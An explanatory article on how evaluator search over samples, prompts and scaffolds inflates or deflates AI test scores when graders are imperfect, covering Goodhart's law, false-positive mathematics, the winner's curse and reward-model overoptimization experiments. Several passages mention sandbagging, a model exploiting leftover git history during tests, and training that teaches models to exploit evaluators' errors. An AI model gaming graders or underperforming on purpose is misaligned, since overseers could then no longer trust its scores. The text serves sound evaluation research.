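# How evaluator search inflates or deflates AI test scores when the grader is imperfect

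## Why evaluators search, and what a grader can get wrong

An evaluation gives an AI system a task and scores its output. The grader is whatever assigns the score, such as a set of software tests, a trained classifier, a person or another language model. Evaluators usually make several attempts and report the best result, because they want to know what the system can do when someone tries to get good results from it. They reword the prompt, add tools and draw several answers. If the grader sometimes passes bad work, this search also finds attempts that were passed by mistake, so the reported score can rise even if the work doesn't improve.

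Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model can find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. The test has 50 open-ended questions, each with many acceptable answers. Such questions give a fuller picture of a model than multiple choice does, but they are much harder to mark automatically, as *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains. So the evaluator uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores the answers against a written rubric. The evaluator writes 100 prompts and runs the whole test with each. The plainest prompt scores 40% and the best scores 62%, and the evaluator reports the 62%.

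The winning prompt may have made the model reason more carefully, or it may have made the model write longer, more confident answers full of the rubric's vocabulary, leading the judge to pass more of the wrong ones. Which of these happened can't be determined from the 62% score alone, so a biologist would have to read the answers.

An answer is a true success if it does what the task was meant to require, whether or not the grader passes it. The grader's score is a proxy score, and this is what the search pushes up. A reported score is inflated if it is above the rate of true success, and deflated if it is below the rate that the model achieved or could have achieved with better handling. The biologist is a gold grader, which the evaluator trusts more than the judge and keeps out of the search to check its result.

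### What the search is for

Some evaluations measure capabilities and others measure propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering like an expert without the necessary knowledge. Capabilities and propensities interact. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that when systems had similar capabilities but different propensities, their performance differed in predictable ways.

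Search suits tests of capability better than tests of propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A test records only performance, so a failure may mean that the model lacks the skill or that this prompt did not bring it out, and it makes sense to try again. With a propensity, an evaluator who tries 100 prompts and finds one that produces a lie has learned that the model can be made to lie, but that worst result is a poor measure of how often it lies in ordinary use. The test format also matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that risk assessments which rely on multiple-choice questions will mischaracterise the real risks.

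Elicitation is the work of bringing out the best performance, or a particular behavior, that a model can produce. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, gives three reasons for it in its 2024 elicitation guidelines. First, someone may steal, open-source or fine-tune the model and so improve it. Second, even if the model stays secure, a large public will try many approaches on it, and nobody can easily put an upper limit on what clever prompting might achieve. Third, a developer might have tweaked the model to fail the specific test tasks, which is harder to get away with when the evaluator tries to make the model succeed.

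The gains from elicitation can be large. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares them to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have elicited hidden capabilities from models long after release. A score from one default prompt therefore understates what a determined user could obtain. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability is a claim about a testing configuration.

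Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats a capability evaluation as a way to put an upper bound on risk. The evaluator picks a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, gets the best performance available on it, and extrapolates to the metric. In human-bounding elicitation, a red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than the lone terrorists it represents, so its best result is a reasonable upper bound on theirs, but not on what the whole machine-learning research community might achieve over several years. Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the possibility that inputs in deployment unlock behavior the tests never triggered, which could happen if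 the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

An inflated score can still serve as an upper bound, so inflation is acceptable when the evaluator faces a single yes-or-no decision and a false alarm does little harm. It becomes a problem when anyone compares scores, because a model tested with 100 prompts will look more capable than an equal model tested with ten. Even the upper bound can fail, because the judge's mistakes may lead the evaluator to select a prompt that draws worse work than another prompt on the list, and so to miss the model's real ceiling.

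METR's guidelines deliberately favor high scores. Evaluators improve their setup on a development set of tasks, run several versions of the model or its tooling, keep the one that performs best and then score it on separate test tasks. When a test run fails for a spurious reason, such as a bug cutting off the instructions or the model refusing on ethical grounds, they may repair the run or count it as a success. The rule for spurious successes is stricter, because a developer might otherwise explain away inconvenient ones. Evaluators should alter and rerun those tasks only if the code has a clear bug or a fresh human trial shows the task to be easier than they thought. This is reasonable for a safety test, but errors in the model's favor will survive more often than errors against it. METR calls the recommendations reasoned guesses that it had not tested. It also acknowledges that another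 team trying 100 strategies might find a large improvement within a week, so it asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy one.

### Samples, prompts, scaffolds and graders

Evaluators search over three things, the simplest of which is samples. The same model answers the same prompt differently each time, so in best-of-n the evaluator draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The related measure pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found pass@5 in Anthropic's virology tests, pass@12 in OpenAI's cyber tests, and 10 to 50 attempts in Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests. It found no mention of elicitation for five other developers, including Meta and xAI. It also summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI, which requires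 signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation.

Second, evaluators can vary the prompts, by hand or with a program that rewrites them and keeps the versions that score well. Third, they can vary the scaffold, which is the code, tools and instructions that let a model act over many steps. A scaffold might give the model a command line, have it criticise its own drafts, or have several copies of it work together. Developers have written such methods into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that lists prompt optimization and multi-agent setups among its techniques and says that the effort should reflect the resources of the actors in each threat model. The search budget is the number of samples, prompts or scaffolds that an evaluator tries before keeping one.

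Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes three kinds of grader. Code-based graders match strings, run software tests or check whether a flight reservation exists in the database. They are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Model-based graders, including LLM judges, can assess free-form work, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against people. Human experts are the usual gold standard, but they are slow and expensive, and Redwood Research points out that people may fail to recognise competent work from a model that surpasses them.

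Even software tests check only part of what a task requires. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied two standard sets of programming problems whose tests have limited coverage, so some wrong programs pass. Resampling does not lower the chance that a wrong program passes, so its accuracy has a ceiling no matter how many samples are drawn. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with manual checking and found that the automatic marks were too high at every number of samples tried. The false positive rate rose with benchmark difficulty.

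### False positives and false negatives

A pass/fail grader can make two kinds of error. In the invented example below, a model attempts 100 tasks and actually succeeds at 20.

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 18 | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Real failure | 8 (false positives) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of real failures that the grader passes, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of real successes that the grader fails, here 2 of 20, also 10%. Although the two rates are equal, the evaluator reports a 26% success rate when the true rate is 20%, because there are four times as many failures as successes to misgrade. Nearly a third of the passes are false. If the model had truly succeeded at 80 tasks, the same grader would have passed 72 of them plus 2 of the 20 failures,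 and the evaluator would have reported a deflated score of 74%. So even without search, this grader inflates scores on hard tasks and deflates them on easy ones. Search adds to the inflation, since each new attempt at a task beyond the model's ability is another chance for a failure to pass.

False negatives can distort scores just as much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the key said "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold. Both changes were made together, so how much of the rise came from the grading is unknown.

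### Goodhart's law

The general principle comes from Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Both are cases of overoptimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true success stalls or falls.

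Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, and all four turn up in grading.

*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, a very high proxy score usually reflects both quality and luck. The judge's random errors will tend to have raised the score of the top prompt out of 100. In this simple model, the winner is still better on average than a prompt picked at random, but its score exaggerates the difference.

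*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a judge may agree with experts on one-page answers but pass almost any ten-page answer, and the winning prompt may be one that produces ten-page answers.

In the *causal* variant, the evaluator's own intervention breaks the link between a feature and the quality it usually indicates. For example, careful answers tend to cite sources, so the evaluator adds an instruction to cite sources, and careless answers then include citations too.

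The *adversarial* variant requires another agent with different goals. For example, a developer that knows which judge the evaluator uses could tune its model to that judge before handing the model over.

Picking among finished samples is pure selection and mainly risks regressional and extremal Goodhart. Rewriting prompts is an intervention, so it can also cause causal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers regressional Goodhart the easiest to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can lower the estimate to correct for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, since behavior changes sharply and often with little warning. An evaluator who measures the judge's error rate on ordinary answers can correct for the noise, but still knows little about how the judge will score the strange answers found by a long search.

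### Who is optimizing

The same flawed grader can come under pressure from the evaluator's search, from the tested model during a run, or from the developer's training.

An evaluator's search can concentrate a grader's mistakes without any bad behavior from the model. Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough, even if nothing in the process represents the grader's flaw. A tested model, by contrast, may find a shortcut by itself in a single run. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of changes to the code) left by earlier trials. Training makes lasting changes to the model's weights. Redwood Research warns that where people cannot tell good work from bad, training may teach a model to exploit errors in human evaluation.

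These causes need different remedies. Deleting leftover files stops a model from reading them but doesn't correct a judge that gives long answers higher scores. The causes also compound. A model that cheats in one run out of 50 has about a 64% chance of cheating at least once in 50 independent runs, and an evaluator who keeps the best run will report the cheating run if it scores highest.

Evidence about the other two optimizers is relevant to the evaluator's search because the grader's flaws affect all three. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. Training can make the model wordier, selection can keep the wordy answers, and prompt optimization can add an instruction to elaborate. Similarly, if a model finds an exploit on its own, a search might hit the same flaw by accident.

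The size of the effect does not carry over as easily between selection and training, because selection can return only what the model already produces at some rate, whereas training can make a very rare behavior common. Wahi argues that training is still not always the more dangerous of the two, since a small change is enough to exploit a grader's flaw that lies close to the model's ordinary behavior. That argument rests on mathematics and a toy calculation, with no new experiments on language models.

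## What probability predicts when search meets grading errors

When a grader gives only a pass or a fail, the result a search reports depends mostly on three numbers: the chance s that one attempt at a task truly succeeds, the grader's false positive rate f, and the number of attempts n. We assume for now that the attempts are independent and that the grader never fails an attempt that truly succeeds.

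An attempt passes if it succeeds, or if it fails and the grader misses the failure, so its chance of passing is s + (1 − s)f. Its chance of not passing is (1 − s)(1 − f). Three results follow:

- The chance that at least one of n attempts passes, which is what pass@n reports, is 1 − [(1 − s)(1 − f)]ⁿ.
- The chance that at least one attempt truly succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.
- The chance that a passing output is correct is s / (s + (1 − s)f).

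*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) reports problems for which models produce a correct solution in 1% of samples or fewer. Suppose a hard task like this has s = 1%, and the grader wrongly passes only 2% of failures.

| Attempts | Some attempt passes (reported) | Some attempt truly succeeds | Something passes, and a random pass is correct | Reported if the model can never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
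| 1 | 3% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 100 | 95% | 63% | 32% | 87% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 34% | nearly 100% |

With 100 attempts, the evaluator will report success 95% of the time, but the model will have found a real solution 63% of the time. Only 34% of the outputs that pass will be correct. If the model can't do the task at all, the evaluator will still report success 87% of the time.

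The share of passing answers that are correct is 34% at every n. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of passing answers as training data, derives the same formula and notes that it does not include the number of samples. More sampling raises the chance that a task has at least one passing answer but does not change the mix of right and wrong answers among the passes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) multiplies that chance by the share of passes that are correct to get the probability that picking a passing output at random yields a correct one. The product can never exceed the share of passes that are correct, so here it is at most 34%. This is the limit on resampling that Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found in programming tests. Raising the limit to 90% on this task would require a grader that passes no more than about one in 900 wrong answers.

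The gap between the reported rate and the rate of real success is 2 percentage points at one attempt, peaks at about 39 points near 55 attempts, and then closes, because a model with any chance of success eventually succeeds. If the model can't do the task at all, the gap never closes. Inflation from repeated attempts is therefore worst on the tasks where an evaluator most wants to know whether the capability exists.

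Small searches are fairly safe from false positives. Iyengar proves that a grader with false positive rate f lowers the chance of picking a correct answer from n attempts by at most n times f, compared with a grader that never passes a wrong answer. If f is 2%, five attempts lower that chance by at most 10 percentage points. At 50 attempts the limit reaches 100 points, so it no longer guarantees anything.

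### Averages over a whole benchmark

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has an average success rate of 27% per try on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten tries. The measured rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. A flawed grader would distort the score most on those 44 problems.

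An audit can easily miss this. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, f is again 2%, and the model solves 25 of the tasks on 20% of attempts but can never solve the other 25. After 100 attempts at each task, the evaluator will report about 47 tasks as solved, and about 22 of those will be false. But an auditor who checks a random sample of all passing outputs will find about 85% of them correct, because most passes come from the solvable tasks. To see the problem, the auditor has to sample passing outputs from each task separately.

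The effect of repeated attempts also depends on how the grader's errors are spread across tasks. An average false positive rate of 2% could mean that the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers on every task. It could also mean that the tests for one task in 50 accept anything and the rest never accept a wrong answer. In the second case, the reported success rate on impossible tasks would stay at 2% however many attempts the evaluator made, instead of reaching 87%. For a given average, repeated attempts inflate the score most when the errors are spread evenly. The evaluator can't tell which case applies from a single overall error rate measured on one answer per task.

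### When the grader gives a number

Many graders give a score, and the evaluator keeps whatever scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z. If "gain" means distance above the average, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

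where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the true quality of an evaluator's prompts has a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has one of 5. The fraction is 100/125, so a prompt that scores 20 points above average is on average 16 points better. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 10, the same prompt is only 10 points better.

The formula requires that quality and noise be independent and that quality follow a normal distribution. The noise must either be normal too, which makes the formula exact, or stay within a narrow range, which makes it a good approximation. Under these conditions a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality, so noise of this kind can exaggerate an improvement but can't turn it into a decline. Gao and colleagues did see true quality fall in their experiments, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart,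 where the grader scores outputs unlike those it was trained on.

This formula starts from a known proxy score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, instead start from the number of candidates, K. They split the grader's error on each candidate into a constant offset b, which is the same for every answer to a given question, and a remainder that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. They assume that large remainders are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with variance v. Then the expected overstatement of the winner is at most

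b + √(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof is short. The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among the K candidates, and the assumption about rare large errors limits how fast that maximum can grow. If v is 25, which is the variance of a normal error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the second term is 10.7 points for 10 candidates, 15.2 for 100 and 21.5 for 10,000. Squaring the search budget multiplies it by only about 1.4.

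Afrin and Shihab also show that the chosen candidate falls short of the best available one in quality by at most 2√(2v log K) on average. This bound doesn't depend on the offset, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which one is highest.

These are ceilings, and the actual errors may be much smaller. In simulations over 120 settings with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its ceiling, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12%. The bigger practical problem is that v is unknown. It concerns the gap between the grader's score and true quality, so nobody can calculate it from the grader's scores alone. Afrin and Shihab tried to derive a guarantee from 80 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. Their guarantee was valid but too wide to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

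The bound covers candidates drawn from a fixed source, such as repeated answers to one prompt. Afrin and Shihab add a condition for adaptive searches, such as a program that rewrites prompts in response to earlier scores. At every step, given the search's full history, the next candidate's error must still average zero and large errors must still be as rare as v implies.

This condition is hard for an adaptive search to meet. It requires that the search's history carry no usable information about the grader's mistakes, but the search uses high scores to decide where to look next. If the judge overrates long answers, for example, the program will soon be writing mostly prompts that produce them. The next candidate's expected error is then positive, and the condition fails.

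### Luck in the test and errors in the grader

Search can inflate scores even when the grader is perfect. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 prompts on 50 tasks, and every prompt has the same 30% chance of success on every task. The prompts' scores will vary around 30% with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about 46%, 16 points above its true success rate.

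Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces it to choosing a prompt and reporting its performance on the same labeled data, and recommends separate data for each step. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula for the case where the prompts do differ in quality. The winner's expected overstatement is

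(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. κ is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.5 for 100. When all the prompts are equally good, h² is zero and the formula gives the 16 points above.

In practice the gain from luck is often smaller, because rewrites of the same prompt tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only tasks where two prompts get different results add noise to their comparison. Based on the variation Hu and Tang measured among rewrites, luck would add very roughly 4 to 12 points in a search of this size.

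The experiments show the effect in a working loop. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for two text-classification tasks and a set of school mathematics problems, all with known answers. In each round, the loop scored four rewrites on a fixed set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Another 600 items were held out from selection. With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out items. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

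Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items never used for selection removed this bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Repeating the runs on the tasks used for selection is a weaker check. It removes luck in the model's sampling, but it doesn't rule out that a prompt happens to suit those tasks.

Published benchmark scores may contain the same bias. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison, using many plausible prompts for each. Most of the models' published scores were above the median score from these prompts. Developers may have reported scores from the prompt that worked best during development, without intending to mislead. Some of those prompts may really be better, so the finding doesn't measure how much of the advantage was luck.

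Luck can even make a system worse when a search runs in rounds. Hu and Tang consider a loop in which every proposed change is slightly harmful and each round draws new test items. Sometimes a harmful change scores well by chance, and the loop keeps it. Each accepted change is reported as a gain, while true performance drifts down. This is consistent with the regressional formula, which compares candidates only with one another, so the best of several harmful changes is still harmful. The assumption isn't far-fetched, since after the first round only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs were improvements.

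An error in the grader can produce the same inflated score, but testing on new tasks will not remove this inflation. Suppose again that all 100 prompts have a true success rate of 30%, and that an LLM judge normally passes 5% of wrong answers. One prompt fills its answers with the rubric's vocabulary, and the judge passes 30% of the wrong ones. An ordinary prompt will average 33.5%, and this one 51%. If it scores 58% on the selection tasks and the evaluator then runs it on 1,000 new ones, its score will fall to about 51%, and only a gold grader will bring it down to 30%.

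Together, the two checks split the 28 points of inflation into 7 points of luck (58% to 51%) and 21 points of grading error (51% to 30%). Of those 21 points, 3.5 were there before any search, because the judge overrates ordinary prompts by that much. Wahi suggests reporting this starting gap separately so readers can tell how much the optimization added. He also points out that new inputs and a new evaluator solve different problems. Testing on new inputs can expose a prompt that memorised the old cases, but it can miss a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere. A second evaluator can expose that shortcut, but it has to mark new inputs to reveal whether the prompt suits only the old ones.

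Asking the same judge again helps only if its verdict on a given answer varies. Iyengar models each answer as having its own chance of passing on any one call. If that chance is always either 0 or 1, a majority vote over any number of calls gives the same result as a single call. Different judges may also share the error. In one mathematics set, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight LLM judges.

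### When more search helps and when it hurts

Some grading errors don't affect the choice of winner. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. Every reported score is too high, but the ranking is right, so more search can't systematically lower true quality.

A pass/fail grader's errors can be similarly harmless. If the earlier grader passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures for every prompt, a true success rate of 20% becomes 26%, as before, and 30% becomes 34%. The 10-point difference shrinks to 8 points, but the better prompt still scores higher, given enough tasks. Search causes problems when the error rates differ between prompts.

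Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how true quality changes as n grows in best-of-n. They replace each proxy score with its percentile among the model's ordinary outputs. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, but as n grows, the winner comes from closer to the top, so the result depends on how true quality varies with the percentile. They distinguish four regimes.

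| Regime | True quality as the proxy score rises | True quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls near the top | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises near the top | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Falls |

As an example of the hacking regime, suppose an output's true quality equals its proxy-score percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to the 95th percentile, and every output above that is worthless. As the number of draws increases, the proxy score of the selected output keeps rising, but its average true quality goes from 0.45 with one draw to a peak of 0.62 with four, then falls below 0.01 with 100. Although the grader is right about 95% of outputs, the top scorer among 100 draws almost always comes from the 5% it gets wrong.

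These four patterns cover every case only if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Khalaf and colleagues' claim that one of the four must occur for any bounded measure of true quality, so that the curve turns at most once, is therefore too strong. If the example is changed so that the top 0.1% of outputs are perfect, true quality peaks at 0.62 with four draws, falls to about 0.09 near 77 draws, and climbs back to 0.63 with 1,000. The condition is plausible for many graders, but an evaluator would need gold scores to confirm it.

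Iyengar shows that, as n grows, the success rate of best-of-n approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest score the judge ever gives. If a judge marks out of 10 and 60% of the answers that get a 10 are correct, the success rate approaches 60%, however well the judge separates the 3s from the 7s.

Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging to avoid the decline, which means limiting how strongly the search follows the proxy. The simplest way is to stop at a smaller n. Another is soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked. A setting called the inverse temperature controls how strongly the choice favors higher scores. At zero, all n outputs have an equal chance, and at very high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. A third method, best-of-Poisson, makes the number of draws random.

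Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the right setting from a sample of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. It estimates how true quality varies with the proxy percentile and solves for the point where a little more optimization would no longer help. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the proxy misleading only for the top-scoring responses. Even when this affected just the top 5%, with roughly 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n at the best setting gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

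HedgeTune needs true scores for a one-time calibration, and a setting tuned on one kind of task may not suit another. An evaluator can use it to choose how far to search, but it doesn't correct the proxy score. That score can still be inflated at the chosen point, so a gold grader has to mark the result.

### Rare but very large errors

The square-root bound relies on large errors being very rare. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly as they get larger, a very high score can be a sign of a grading error rather than a good answer. Suppose that true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that once in 10,000 answers the judge misreads the rubric and adds at least 50 points. If an answer scores 50 points above average, true quality alone could explain the score only by being ten standard deviations above its mean, which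 has a probability of less than one in 10²². The judge has almost certainly misread the rubric, and the answer is probably of average quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that expected true quality grows without limit as the evaluator demands a higher score, provided that quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail. The error still inflates the score. With heavy-tailed errors, demanding a higher score can end up selecting mostly for errors.

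How bad this gets depends on the optimization method. A common safeguard in training is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from where it started. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that this penalty does not solve the problem when the errors are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad family of reward distributions. It gives an upper bound on the best-of-n reward that grows as (log n) to the power 1/θ, where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. This is the familiar square root of log n at θ = 2 and the square of log n at θ = 0.5, which is about ten times as large for 100 samples. The bound offers some protection, but it doesn't guarantee that true quality improves.

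Most evaluation scores have a maximum, so they can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but rare errors can still decide the result of a long search. Suppose a judge marks out of 100 and, because of a parsing fault, gives full marks to one answer in 1,000 regardless of quality, while no other answer gets more than 90. The faulty mark decides the result of a best-of-10 search 1% of the time, a best-of-1,000 search 63% of the time, and a best-of-10,000 search nearly always. When it does, the winner is on average no better than a random answer. An evaluator who checks 100 random answers would have a 90% chance of missing the fault.

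### Distance from the starting behavior

Wahi shows that the distance a search moves a model's outputs from its ordinary behavior limits how much inflation the search can add. If the grader's errors span a range of width M and the KL divergence from ordinary behavior is d, the average gap between proxy and true score can change by at most M√(d/2). For best-of-n, d is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 samples.

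The bound is too loose to be much help. For scores between 0 and 1, M can be as large as 2. At M = 2, the bound on the gain from best-of-2 is 0.62, and the bound for best-of-4 exceeds 1, the largest possible gap between two such scores.

A ceiling also doesn't show which method will do worse, because that depends on whether the search moves toward the grader's errors. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all of them worthless, where the grader wrongly gives full marks to the second. One method shifts most of the probability to the first output, which cuts the average proxy score from 0.33 to 0.15 with a divergence of 0.280. Another method raises the probability of the second output from 0.33 to 0.40, which increases inflation even though the divergence is only 0.013.

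Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so they advise against using divergence to compare the two. A model's outputs can change in many ways without affecting the score, while a small, targeted change can have a large effect on it.

If method B can produce every behavior that method A can, the worst inflation possible under B is always at least as large as under A. But a real search may never find the worst case its method allows. Wahi illustrates this with exact calculations for two searches over five possible outputs. One search is ordinary best-of-n. The other, a stand-in for prompt optimization, can shift the output probabilities only in one fixed pattern and only up to a limit.

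When the grader overrated two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n first raised true quality from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowered it toward 0.10 as the number of samples grew. The restricted search ended at 0.60 because it couldn't concentrate on those rare outputs. When the grader instead overrated the most common output, which was worthless, the restriction gave no protection, and the search ended with a proxy score of 0.87 and a true quality of 0.04.

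For prompts, the length of an edit is an even poorer guide to divergence. One added line can change most of a model's answers, and a page of new instructions may change hardly any, so limiting the size of edits doesn't limit the divergence or the inflation that comes with it.

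## Experiments that compare the optimized score with a trusted one

Theory can bound how far search inflates a score, but measuring the actual inflation requires an experiment. Experimenters usually search with one grader, then score the result with a trusted "gold" grader. Repeating this at several search budgets shows how the gap between the two scores grows.

For best-of-n, a single pool of N outputs per question is enough to estimate results for every n up to N. The experimenter scores each output with both graders and ranks the outputs by proxy score. In a random subset of n outputs, the output ranked i-th from the bottom of the pool has the highest proxy score with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected true quality of best-of-n. Paying people for gold scores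 on thousands of answers to each of many questions would cost too much, so the largest experiments use a big model as the gold grader and smaller models as the proxies.

### Best-of-n against a reward model

Gao and colleagues ran this experiment at OpenAI in 2022, and later work builds on it. Their graders were reward models, which are language models adapted to output a single number and trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The gold grader had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. In most runs, a model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers to a wide range of ordinary instructions.

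One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked the answers, the top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", and the top answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 for the first answer to 0.90 for the second, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Single questions behave erratically, but the average over many questions followed a smooth curve that rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with the formula

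R = d(a − bd),

where R is the gain in gold score over an ordinary answer, a and b are constants fitted to the data, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the search's outputs and the model's ordinary ones.

The KL divergence compares the probability that the search returns an output with the probability that the model produces it in a single try. It is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over the outputs the search returns. If the search just returns the model's first output, the two probabilities are always equal and the divergence is 0.

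For best-of-n the ratio has a simple form. Suppose an output has a higher proxy score than a share q of the model's ordinary outputs. It wins if the other n − 1 draws all fall below it, which has probability qⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could have produced it, so the ratio is nqⁿ⁻¹. Among winners the average of log q is −1/n, which gives the formula mentioned earlier:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence therefore grows slowly. It is 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

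The table below works through the formula with invented coefficients, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2.

| Samples (n) | KL | d | True gain (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The true gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). Here the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 samples, with a gain of 0.80. At 60,000 samples, the true gain has fallen back to roughly what four samples gave. Any n from 30 to 1,000 gives a true gain within 5% of the peak. An evaluator who stops in that range loses little in the quality of the chosen answer, but the proxy score keeps rising, so the reported result is more inflated at 1,000 samples than at 30.

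Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to 1,000 samples, then tested it by running the search to 60,000. It predicted the gold scores well, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact, although d grew by a smaller factor than the number of samples. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose almost in a straight line with d but bent slightly. The gold-score formula therefore predicts true quality but not inflation, which also depends on the proxy score.

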